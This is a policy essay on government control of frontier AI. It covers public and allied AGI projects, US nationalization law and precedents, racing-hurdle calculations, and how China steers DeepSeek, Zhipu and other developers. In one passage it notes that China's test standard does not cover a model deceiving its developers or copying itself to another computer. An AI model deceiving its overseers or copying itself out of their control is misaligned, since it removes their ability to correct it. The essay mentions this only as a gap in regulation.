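The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give the AI industry's orders the military's highest priority rating, so that suppliers would have to fill them before other orders. The companies would have worked as contractors and remained privately owned.

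Critics noted that the commission offered little evidence that China was racing to AGI. The commission's proposal also made speed the purpose of the program and gave safety no comparable role. If officials found a dangerous flaw, they would have to choose between taking time to fix it and pursuing the goal Congress had funded.

Congress did not create the proposed Manhattan Project-style program for AGI. In January 2025 Trump instead welcomed Stargate, OpenAI's privately financed data-center venture, at the White House. In November 2025 he compared Genesis to the Manhattan Project, but gave it scientific goals and set no deadline for AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast in *Situational Awareness* (chapter IV, "The Project") that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. Genesis is not that project, but the forecast could still come true.

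Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a US national project with private development under light regulation. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI. They judge that a national project would lower the risk of misuse from high to low, because one organization could apply safeguards and limit the spread of models. But they also judge that it would raise the risk of war from medium to high, and that the risk of loss of control would be high in both cases. Their judgment about loss of control seems right for a project that races as the commission wanted, but a national project under orders to go slowly could be much safer.

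### An allied project

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together with private companies, at facilities with extensive security controls. Countries would join partly for access to advanced chips. The partners would begin with a pilot, increase their investment according to its results, bring in the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

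Belfield argues that a project shared by several governments could be safer, more legitimate, less adversarial and less prone to misuse than one led by a single state or by large technology companies. If the governments had to agree on how to use a system, no single leader could easily turn it against other countries or political opponents. Allies would also have less reason to start competing projects.

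A multinational project's advantage in preventing loss of control depends on whether an ally can delay a training run. If the United States owned the data centers and could continue alone, Britain or Japan could object but not stop it. A rule letting any major partner require more testing would give the project a check that a national project lacks. Belfield's wider plan would also help, because it includes risk assessments before frontier training and an international agency to monitor national regulation.

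The order of the steps creates two problems. Until the partners merge the other projects into their own, their project is just another competitor. They would also approach adversaries last, when China might already have responded to a coalition that excluded it.

Belfield expected that only the richest companies and states would be able to afford to train frontier AI. Companies have since raised far more than seemed likely in 2024, so the leading ones don't need a public partner's money. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes instead that companies keep developing AI, with their shares spread widely among investors around the world and governments setting a framework for responsible development.

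### A cautious public competitor

A government could also enter the race to build AGI to slow it down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that "cautious public entry" can improve welfare in some environments. UChicago Harris explains that a public project that puts safety before speed offers a safer way to reach AGI and can encourage private competitors to take more care.

This works only if the project is cautious. If it raced, it would be one more competitor and make the race more dangerous. Companies would also have to believe it would stay cautious when it fell behind, which is when politicians would most want it to hurry.

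Armstrong and colleagues' older model can show what else matters, although they did not use it for this purpose. The following results come from solving it again for their example of two equally matched companies at full enmity, with an added public project that always takes every precaution.

| Public project | Each company's safety level | Chance that the public project wins | Probability of disaster |
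|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 percent | None | 50 percent |
| As capable as the companies, which hate to lose to it | 48 percent | 4 percent | 50 percent |
| As capable as the companies, which would be content if it won | 68 percent | 10 percent | 29 percent |
| Far more capable than the companies, which hate to lose to it | 27 percent | 60 percent | 29 percent |

(In the last row, the project's capability lies between 1 and 2, while each company's lies between 0 and 1.)

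A project that takes every precaution but is only as capable as the companies hardly ever wins, so it barely changes the danger. It does much more good if the companies can accept its victory, perhaps because it has promised to share its technology with them. A project with a very large lead also helps. The companies cut more corners to catch up, but they usually fail.

Both helpful cases would be hard to achieve. Switzerland is pursuing a similar approach, according to UChicago Harris. Its public institutions released an open language model, Apertus, in 2025, but the largest version had only 70 billion parameters. A model so far behind the frontier gives companies little reason to change their plans. A cautious project near the frontier would help more, though Gan finds that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

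### Who may delay the launch

In May 1961, President Kennedy publicly set Apollo a deadline of the end of the decade to land a man on the Moon and bring him home. NASA ran the program and companies built the spacecraft. In late 1965, Apollo's director, Samuel Phillips, sharply criticized the command module's contractor for delays and poor workmanship. On January 27, 1967, a fire in the module killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin was full of pure oxygen and flammable material, and its hatch opened inward, so the crew could not get out. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous because the rocket carried no fuel.

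NASA then used its power to delay, flying no crew for more than 20 months while engineers replaced the hatch and much of the flammable material. It still met Kennedy's deadline with five months to spare. But by August 1968 the pressure had returned. The lunar lander was behind schedule, and the CIA had warned that the Soviet Union might soon send people around the Moon. NASA's managers decided to send Apollo 8 there on the first crewed flight of the Saturn V, a rocket that had lost two engines on its previous test. The flight succeeded, but the same officials were responsible for judging its risks and for meeting the deadline.

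Extending Gan's formula to deadlines shows how strong that pressure can be. A state project without competitors has a racing hurdle of 0.25 percent a month, the discount rate. If its leaders would lose a tenth of what success is worth to them by finishing just after the deadline, their hurdle rises to about 10 percent in the month that decides whether they meet it. That is higher than the 8.25 percent for three racing companies. Once they have missed the deadline, the hurdle falls back to 0.25 percent.

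Operation Warp Speed, the US program for COVID-19 vaccines, kept its deadline separate from the decision on whether the vaccines were safe. In May 2020 officials promised 300 million doses, with the first due by January 2021. They saved time mainly by paying companies to make doses while trials were running. If a vaccine had failed, the government would have thrown the doses away and lost the money it spent on them.

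The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which did not run the program, decided when a vaccine was safe enough. After a volunteer in AstraZeneca's trial fell ill in September 2020, the American part of the trial stopped for more than six weeks until the FDA let it resume. In October the agency asked manufacturers for about two months of safety data after vaccination. This standard, which the White House had resisted, made authorization before the November election very unlikely. The FDA kept to the standard and authorized the first vaccine on December 11. By the end of January, companies had released only about 64 million doses, well short of the program's goal.

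A state-directed AI program could copy this arrangement. The state could pay for data centers and electricity before it knew whether a model would pass its tests, and let an agency that isn't responsible for meeting the deadline decide whether to train or release the model. The agency would need authority over the research as well as the release, as the FDA has over human trials, because an AI system can do harm during a test. No US agency has that authority over AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most relevant expertise, but it cannot stop a training run.

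### The five questions

1. *Who decides the pace and the release date?* The state does for the work it directs, although under a prize or grant the researchers have more freedom. Genesis leaves the pace of frontier training to companies.
2. *Who bears the losses?* Taxpayers pay for most failed work, and contractors may earn money even if the project fails. The state can also shield them from liability, as it did for vaccine makers in 2020. The public bears most of the harm from a catastrophe.
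3. *Who can order a stop?* The state can stop work that it pays for, but companies can continue with their own money unless a law forbids it. In an allied project, the answer depends on whether each partner has a right to delay.
4. *Is the rival to be beaten a company or a state?* Trump presented Genesis as part of a race between countries, but it does not convert the commercial race, because companies still set the pace at the frontier. The commission's program would have converted it to the extent that its contracts set the pace, since its stated purpose was to reach AGI before China.
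5. *Would a rival government answer with a program of its own?* Genesis invites other countries to build similar scientific platforms, which need not be dangerous. A publicly announced race to AGI is far more likely to provoke a matching program, and China already has state laboratories on which to build one.

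## Nationalization

Under nationalization, a state that owns or runs every frontier developer in its territory can speed up, slow down or stop their work. A state that only funds research through contracts has less control, because a company that loses its contract can continue with its own money.

The US government has not taken over an AI developer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. He also said that nationalization doesn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory", Futurism reported.

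### Five forms of takeover

A government could buy the companies. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its November offer price, and Altman's 5 percent offer was based on a valuation of $852 billion for OpenAI. Together they would cost almost $2 trillion, more than a quarter of annual federal spending, and the government would still have to buy xAI and Google DeepMind. The prospect of a purchase could also speed up the race. If owners expect the government to pay market value in two years, each developer gains by being ahead then. The government could avoid this by fixing the prices early.

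In a seizure with compensation, the government pays the owners but does not need their consent. It may take control and leave them the title, as President Wilson did with the railroads in December 1917, when wartime traffic had congested them. Congress guaranteed the companies their average operating income from the three years ending in June 1917, and the government returned their lines in March 1920.

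A merger combines the researchers, computers and models of several developers in one project. Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that labs would more or less voluntarily join such a project, a joint venture with cloud companies and the government.

The state can also own a laboratory and hire a contractor to run it. Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, and the University of California ran Los Alamos, where the first atomic bombs were developed, from 1943 to 2006. The government owns the site and sets the mission, while the contractor employs the scientists and doesn't have to follow civil-service pay scales.

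Finally, Congress could ban private companies from training frontier models. A ban alone would not transfer any company's property to the government, but combined with a public project it would create a state monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the sole owner of fissionable material and of nearly all the plants that produced it. Companies could not own reactors until 1954 or reactor fuel until 1964. But there was no private nuclear industry to dispossess in 1946, whereas AI companies already have shareholders and customers.

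A ban would also need a definition of the frontier. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill introduced that September, defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As training methods improve, developers can build stronger models below any such threshold, and the bill would require Congress to approve each change to the threshold.

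### What a president can do alone

The most often discussed law is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026. Title I lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other orders and allocate materials, services and facilities. Title VII lets him demand information, and President Biden used it to make developers report on training and safety tests. Using Title I would be an enormous escalation, according to Lawfare, and its legality would depend on what the government demanded. Ordering a model that a company already sells is similar to ordering steel plate, but ordering the company to retrain the model without its safeguards would require it to make a product that doesn't exist.

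The Defense Production Act's broad definition of national defense includes homeland security and military production, according to the Mercatus Center, so AI would probably fall within it. But the law firm Jones Walker says the allocation power has been largely untested since the Korean War, and Business Today (2026) notes that the Act doesn't typically permit the government to seize companies. The original version let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Congress last extended the remaining powers through September 2026, according to Lawfare, so any order after that would depend on another renewal.

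Under a 1948 law on military supplies, the president can take possession of a company's plant and run it, for fair compensation, if the company refuses a compulsory order for articles that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. An AI model on general sale probably would not qualify as such an article.

Declaring a national emergency lets the president use powers that Congress has written into particular laws. It doesn't give him a general power to seize property. Under the best known of these laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, he can freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. He can confiscate it only during hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who took part in them. None of this would let him take over an American developer.

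In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills hours before a strike, without relying on a statute. The Defense Production Act contained a seizure power at the time, but the government considered its procedure too slow. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither had given Truman this one. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, which had declined in 1947 to let presidents seize plants to settle labor disputes.

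The steel ruling limits presidents but does not stop Congress from authorizing a takeover. It also came eight weeks after the seizure. Truman could return the mills much as he had found them, but an administration that held an AI lab for that long could copy its model weights, and no court could be sure of recovering every copy.

### Whether the owners get paid

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, which usually means market value. In a 1984 case involving the pesticide maker Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets, though intangible, can be property under the amendment. Model weights would probably qualify too.

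The same decision suggests a way to get weights without paying. The Court held that Monsanto had no claim over data it had submitted knowing that the government might use them, in return for permission to sell its products. The 2025 Senate bill has a similar structure. Developers would have to give the Energy Department their weights, code and training data on request, and could not release an advanced model if they refused. (A 2015 ruling about raisin growers makes this less certain, because the Court declined to treat selling ordinary produce as a special privilege that the government grants.)

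The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the state to take over the AI companies without compensation. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), he points out that a senior Anthropic researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He also attacks a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal, so Ackerman is unfair to read the bill as permission to harm up to 50 people. He is more persuasive in his underlying argument that people who think their product might cause extinction have a weak claim to decide alone whether to build it.

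Some readers took the column as a call for a bailout. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), he replied that the owners should get nothing and said the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. The Act doesn't authorize that, and the Fifth Amendment is an obstacle to any other law that would. Confiscation would also wipe out the shares of the companies' employees, whom the state would need to keep the labs running. Ackerman mentions France, which paid large sums for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s after its constitutional court rejected the first compensation terms as too low.

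### What a state would have to hold

A frontier developer depends on weights, chips and people, and a government can't seize all of them in the same way.

| Asset | What the state can do | What can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copy them within hours | Other copies, unless the state finds and deletes them |
| Chips and data centers | Seize them, though they often belong to a cloud company | Very little in the short term |
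| Staff and their know-how | Offer pay, a mission or a visa | Anyone who wants to go |

Model weights are the easiest part of a lab to seize, but they lose their value quickly. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, estimates that a seized model would fall behind the best closed models within three months.

Chips last longer, and any competent lab can use them. But a government that seized Anthropic alone would take on its roughly $800 billion in computing commitments without owning most of the chips.

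Staff are the hardest part of an AI developer for a government to keep. The Constitution bans forced labor, and California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Much of what researchers know about making a training run succeed isn't written down, so the government could lose that knowledge if they leave. jhallard notes that Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars each and still didn't return to the frontier.

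To show how coercion might fail, jhallard imagines the government forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its refusals. The work takes twice as long because people stop staying late and start documenting everything to protect themselves. Three or four important people leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers. Investors and customers then lose confidence, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. The scenario is invented, but it is plausible and worrying that a takeover meant to remove safeguards would first drive out the people best able to notice misalignment.

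jhallard also gives an important counterargument, which is that labs are automating their own research. A lab that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers stops functioning under pressure, while one that needs 15 executives and a large automated system is much more like an ordinary defense contractor. The government could therefore gain control by waiting. By then, however, fewer people inside the lab would be able to notice that something was wrong.

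How much the staff matter also depends on the purpose of the takeover. A government that wants to win an AI race needs researchers who work hard and willingly. One that wants to stop the race mainly needs the chips, because even the best researchers can't train a frontier model without them. If the researchers moved to a country with enough chips, though, they could resume the work there.

### The case for a takeover and the replies

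Aschenbrenner argued for a government project mainly on security grounds. He thought that no startup could protect superintelligence from Chinese spies or be accountable for its use, and that a government project could use a secure lead to spend time on safety. Cheng and Katzke replied that less drastic government powers would be enough, and that the government should take over developers only as a last resort.

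Events up to December 2026 fit Cheng and Katzke's view better, although one obstacle they saw, separating AI labs from giant parent companies, doesn't apply to Anthropic or OpenAI. They also expected that the US government would not slow AI development without an international agreement that included China. If so, the government may meet its security goals with powers short of ownership and still leave the commercial race as fast as before.

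The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett compare AI to nuclear technology, which states control because it can produce both electricity and bombs. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) answers that officials can guard reactors and uranium, but can't fence off code and know-how that have already spread around the world. Khanna concedes that the comparison partly holds for the most capable models. It holds better for the chips that train them, which are physical objects in large buildings. Khanna also warns that AI from state-run labs might be safer but arrive later and be less capable. For someone worried about loss of control, the delay could be a benefit, provided that other countries didn't use it to get ahead.

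Adam Thierer objects to small government stakes because competition finds what works by trial and error, and this objection is stronger against a full takeover. In his R Street Institute article, he also argues that the history of state control over communications technology shows dangers for free speech as well as innovation. Trial and error works well when a failed product costs its maker money and others learn from it, but badly if one failure could be catastrophic for everyone. His argument does apply to safety research, however, because a single project would probably try fewer ways of aligning AI than several competing labs. His concern about freedom is also serious, because a government with the only frontier models would have an extraordinary advantage over its critics and political opponents.

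On the left, Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI is designed to cheapen labor and concentrate power, and that changing its owner wouldn't change this. Public ownership could change what a lab builds if the new owners gave it different goals, but the objection is right that the transfer alone doesn't supply those goals. Nor does the transfer alone make a lab safer, since a nationalized lab under orders to beat China may be no more careful than a private one.

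In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose nationalizing the companies only if they fail financially. A failing company would cost less and might welcome a buyer. Anthropic's record share sale in November shows that markets had not rejected it, so the condition isn't met for now. A takeover triggered by financial failure also might not come when the technology became dangerous.

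### The words "potential nationalization" in Congress

A discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, would have the Energy Department test advanced models and develop options, "including potential nationalization", for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The draft does not order a takeover. The summary in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, 2026) omits the phrase about nationalization.

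Blackburn took this language from the 2025 Senate bill sponsored by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Both texts also require developers to hand over model weights, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for refusing. The weights requirement would matter more in practice than the study of nationalization, because the government would already have copies of the models if it later decided to take over a developer.

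The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objects to the bill because weights fit on a thumb drive and every extra copy is another target for spies. It counts 159 successful intrusions at the Energy Department between 2010 and 2014, and cites a 2025 breach at a plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons. This is a good argument against the bill, which would leave the companies' copies in place, but a weaker one against a merger, which could reduce the number of places that hold frontier weights.

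### Three companies become one project

Gan built his model for competing companies. The calculation below extends it to states, and assumes that they respond to delay as companies do.

If the government merges three equal developers and no other country has a comparable project, the racing hurdle falls to 0.25 percent a month, as it does for companies under a common rule.

Now suppose that an equally advanced foreign project exists. There are two competitors, and the prize share changes as well. Gan sets the commercial prize at three times what each developer has without it. With three developers the prize is therefore 3/(3 + 3), or 0.5, of everything at stake, and with two it is 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6. The hurdle is

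2 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 0.6 = 5.0% a month

| Competitors | Racing hurdle, per month | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project, no rival | 0.25% | 69 | 6% |
| One project and an equal foreign rival | 5.0% | 28 | 53% |
| Three companies | 8.3% | 18 | 75% |
| Three companies and an equal foreign rival | 10.6% | 15 | 81% |

The last row matters because a foreign rival that exists after a merger probably existed before it. Counting that rival both before and after the merger makes the merger look better, with a fall from 81 to 53 percent.

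These results assume that a month's lead is worth as much to a state as to a company. If the contest between states is about 1.7 times as decisive, with κ near 0.13, the hurdle for two states rises to about 8.3 percent and the gain over three companies disappears. A one-year lead would then multiply a state's odds of winning by almost five, compared with 2.5 in Gan's baseline. A larger prize alone would not eliminate the gain, because at the original κ the hurdle would reach only 8.0 percent even if the winner took everything.

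A contest between states could be that decisive if the loser had no chance to recover. A company can win customers back with its next model after a disappointing one, but a country might be unable to catch up if its rival used AI to disable its data centers or defenses. A lead would also matter more if AI sped up AI research so much that the leader kept pulling away. But a state that fell behind might steal the leader's weights, and a nuclear arsenal would protect it from many of the consequences of losing. Nobody has measured κ for states, so the model can't show whether a merger would reduce the danger.

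Impatience could also cancel the gain. If leaders on both sides wanted results before an election or a party congress and discounted the future by 1.9 percent a month, the hurdle would again be about 8.3 percent. Gan also holds each developer's computing power fixed, but a merged project could pool the computing power of all three companies. The formula doesn't show whether the project would use the extra for safety research or to go faster.

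### The five questions

1. *Who decides the pace and the release date?* The state does, for every developer it takes over. A contractor may manage the daily work, but the government sets the goals and can change the deadline.
2. *Who bears the losses?* Taxpayers do after a purchase or a compensated seizure. The former owners lose everything in a confiscation and may lose a great deal under a ban. The public still bears most of the harm from a catastrophe.
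3. *Who can order a stop?* The government can stop all the work it controls, and no domestic competitor can carry on if it has taken over every developer or banned private training. It can't stop a foreign project.
4. *Is the rival to be beaten a company or a state?* A full merger ends the commercial race at home. If its purpose is to beat China, it converts that race into an interstate one. If its purpose is to slow down whatever China does, it does not.
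5. *Would a rival government answer with a program of its own?* It has more reason to after a takeover than under any other arrangement, because one government would then control all of its country's strongest AI. A takeover meant as a pause could provoke the same response, since a pause and a secret sprint might look alike from abroad.

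## How China steers its developers

China has not nationalized its leading AI developers either. Founders and private investors hold majority stakes in the startups DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot and in the larger companies Alibaba and ByteDance. But the state buys shares in developers, subsidizes their computing power, registers their models and can keep their staff from leaving the country, often all at once.

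### Shares in DeepSeek

DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. In May, while DeepSeek was still negotiating the investment, Fortune (2026) wrote, "The check came from the Chinese government," and named the lead investor as the Big Fund, which finances Chinese chipmakers. The Next Web's *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* suggested that DeepSeek was becoming a "state-backed national champion".

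The deal that closed in June was different. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was the largest investor, with about 20 billion of roughly 50 billion yuan, according to Jiang and Chen, in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*. The state's part was about 1 billion yuan from the National AI Industry Investment Fund. (The Big Fund had supplied nearly all of that fund's capital, which may explain the earlier reports.)

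The AI fund got unusually good terms. Other outside investors had to join a partnership that Liang manages, give up their votes and promise not to sell for five years, as 陈 reported in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (2026). The fund invested directly, kept its votes and can sell when it likes. The internet company Tencent paid ten times as much and got no vote. But the fund held only about 0.28 percent of DeepSeek, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). That stake is too small to decide anything, and nobody has reported that it came with a veto or a board seat.

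DeepSeek's second funding round, in October, raised 105.5 billion yuan, or $15.8 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state institutions were among the investors. They supplied 27 percent of the money, up from 2 percent in the first round, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).

Their share of the company is much smaller. The partnership for second-round investors owns 17.265 percent of DeepSeek and again gives them no votes, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. China Mobile and CITIC Securities each hold 7.65 percent of that partnership, a fund linked to China Life holds 4.78 percent and China Telecom holds 2.87 percent, according to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*. Adding the smaller state investors and the AI fund brings the state's total to about 5 percent of DeepSeek. The state's voting stake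 is at most 0.4 percent of the company.

刘 explains in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (2026) that Liang keeps control because he owns 99 percent of the company that manages both partnerships. 杨 reports that DeepSeek vetted its investors, gave them little information and left them almost no room to bargain. One state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from joining such a structure. These facts are hard to reconcile with the idea that the state bought control of DeepSeek.

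### Shares in Zhipu, Moonshot and ByteDance

Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, has more state shareholders with voting rights. Between November 2024 and May 2025, investors belonging to Beijing, two of its districts, Shanghai's Pudong district and the city of Zhuhai paid 2 billion yuan for new shares. If they kept all those shares, they owned nearly 8 percent of Zhipu when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The state's total stake was probably higher, because Hangzhou and Chengdu had also announced investments.

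Zhipu's founders and their allies controlled 36.96 percent of the votes before the listing, according to DIGITIMES, and the new shares reduced that to about 34 percent. The chairman, Liu Debing, accounted for 20.82 percent of all shares at the listing, according to etnet's *Company Information*. Unlike Liang, the founders could be outvoted if enough other shareholders united.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is unlisted and discloses much less. Alibaba reported in 2024 that it had bought about 36 percent of the company. Later funding rounds have diluted that share. China Mobile reportedly joined a round in 2026.

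The best-known golden share in a Chinese AI developer is at ByteDance. In 2021 an entity linked to the internet regulator bought 1 percent of one of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiaries and got the right to appoint one of its three directors. The subsidiary held licenses for ByteDance's news and video services, so the state probably wanted to influence what people read and watch. ByteDance has since become a leading AI developer, but it isn't public whether that director has any say over its models.

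| Developer | Known state holding | Say that comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About 5 percent | Votes on at most 0.4 percent |
| Zhipu | At least 8 percent or so at its listing | Ordinary votes |
| Moonshot | No reliable total | Unknown |
| ByteDance | 1 percent of one subsidiary | One of the subsidiary's three directors |

### Permission to raise money

Officials can also affect a training budget without owning shares. In June 2026 Zhipu planned to raise 15 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange and spend 12 billion of it on its general-purpose models, according to 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026). Zhipu could not pay for this from sales, since its 2025 revenue was 724 million yuan and it lost 4.7 billion that year.

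Zhipu's share sale needs approval from China's securities regulator and the exchange, according to a filing by its listed company, Knowledge Atlas Technology. DeepSeek reportedly plans to list in Shanghai in 2027 and would need the same approval. Regulators used this power in November 2020 to stop a record share sale by Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticized them shortly before.

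### Computing power and state customers

Several Chinese cities give AI startups vouchers for computing power. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that these were typically worth between $140,000 and $280,000, which helps a small company but is trivial next to Zhipu's plans. Cheap electricity matters more. The newspaper reported in 2025 that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut power bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips. DeepSeek is building a large data center in Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), so a similar discount would give it a reason to buy from Huawei instead of Nvidia.

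The government prefers Chinese chips because it wants China to depend less on American suppliers, and this preference has already delayed a model from one of the country's best developers. According to the Financial Times, officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei chips for the successor to its R1 model. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, and the model missed its planned launch in May 2025.

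State-owned companies are important users of Chinese models, but this does not always give the state leverage. Within weeks of DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, all three state telecom operators offered the model on their cloud services. They didn't have to pay DeepSeek, because it had published the weights under a free license, so the state had no large payment to withhold. The state can more easily influence Zhipu by withholding payment, because Zhipu has thousands of institutional customers.

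The Cairo Review describes a broader effort to organize the industry around state infrastructure. The agency that oversees the largest state-owned companies has urged them to invest in computing power and strengthen open-source collaboration. The current five-year plan also covers government purchases of computing services, computer leasing, model evaluation and national monitoring.

### Registration before launch

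Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. By the end of 2024, companies had registered 302 services.

A 2024 technical standard sets out how a company should test its model. The test questions cover 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination and violations of privacy. In a random sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

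These rules give the state a legal power over public release that the US government lacks, since the American review is voluntary. But they mostly concern what a model writes. The 31 risks do not include a model deceiving its developers or copying itself to another computer. A company can also train a model and use it internally without registering it. A government safety framework of September 2025 discusses loss of control, but companies do not have to follow it.

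### State laboratories

China also runs its own laboratories. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city and the science ministry support, presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. Tang Jie, who led that work, also co-founded Zhipu. The Shanghai AI Laboratory releases its own models and helped write a framework for managing severe AI risks, including loss of control.

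Neither laboratory is ahead of the private companies. They have mattered more for training researchers and, in Shanghai's case, for studying safety problems that a company competing commercially might neglect.

### Keeping people and technology at home

In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Officials apparently feared losing secrets. The travel limits also make it harder for Chinese researchers to discuss safety with foreign colleagues in person.

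The government has also stopped a foreign acquisition. Manus, an AI agent startup, moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry announced a review in January 2026, officials reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China, and in April the government ordered the companies to undo the deal. Manus did not train frontier models, so the order had little direct effect on the race. But it showed other founders that moving their headquarters abroad might not free them from Beijing's control.

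On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In this respect it is narrower than the US order against Fable 5. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

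The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. If that means a developer needs even a simple license before it publishes the weights of a new restricted model, officials can delay publication by withholding the license. The government would then have some authority over the release of open models, which registration doesn't clearly give it.

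### Who decides on training and release

For now, developers make most of these decisions themselves. Jiang and Chen report that Liang told investors DeepSeek wanted to do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models and nothing else. According to 智东西, he doubled the target for the second funding round because the price of Nvidia's best chips kept rising and he wanted protection against a possible AI bubble. The money is for training, computing power and staff. DeepSeek also announced its own schedule for V4, with a preview in April 2026 and the full version in July.

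State policy and the companies' plans often coincide, which makes the state's influence hard to measure. Beijing has promoted open-source AI in successive national plans, and President Xi Jinping endorsed it again at a conference in 2026. Liang also believes in publishing models, and he told investors before the first round that he would continue to do so, according to The Decoder.

American export controls may have encouraged openness too. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers copied code repositories related to language models to work on them. Around major US policy announcements, weekly copies per repository rose by 0.143 for repositories linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. The study shows only a correlation, and it measures interest in open models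 more than companies' reasons for releasing them, but it gives some reason to doubt that Beijing is responsible for every open release.

Chinese developers compete intensely, and local governments help sustain the competition by backing different companies. Gan's formula gives a racing hurdle of 14 percent a month for six equally advanced developers, compared with 8.25 percent for three. Gan did not choose the model's values with China in mind, and Chinese developers are not equally matched. But a country with many competing developers has the same difficulty with unilateral restraint as the United States, unless its government sets a common pace.

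### Steering or seizure

The Cairo Review calls the Chinese arrangement "state steering" and argues that Beijing has less need to seize an AI company because it can already influence one through regulators, party channels, state customers and access to computing power. Seizing a company could also make it less useful, because a lab that had to report to a bureaucracy might lose its best researchers and develop models more slowly, even with privileged access to state computers. Chinese officials appear to know this, since their policy documents stress better pay, freedom to move between companies and institutes, and support for private business.

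The delay to DeepSeek's model and the departure of Manus are consistent with this argument. But each is a single case, and travel limits have the opposite effect by making it harder for talent to leave. A government that cared more about control than speed might accept such setbacks.

According to the Cairo Review, Beijing would probably consider stronger measures if an indispensable company resisted its guidance, AI caused a serious security incident, or a crisis broke out over Taiwan. A dangerous American breakthrough could have the same effect. Even then, officials would probably begin with stricter licensing, compulsory access to models and direct instructions to the company.

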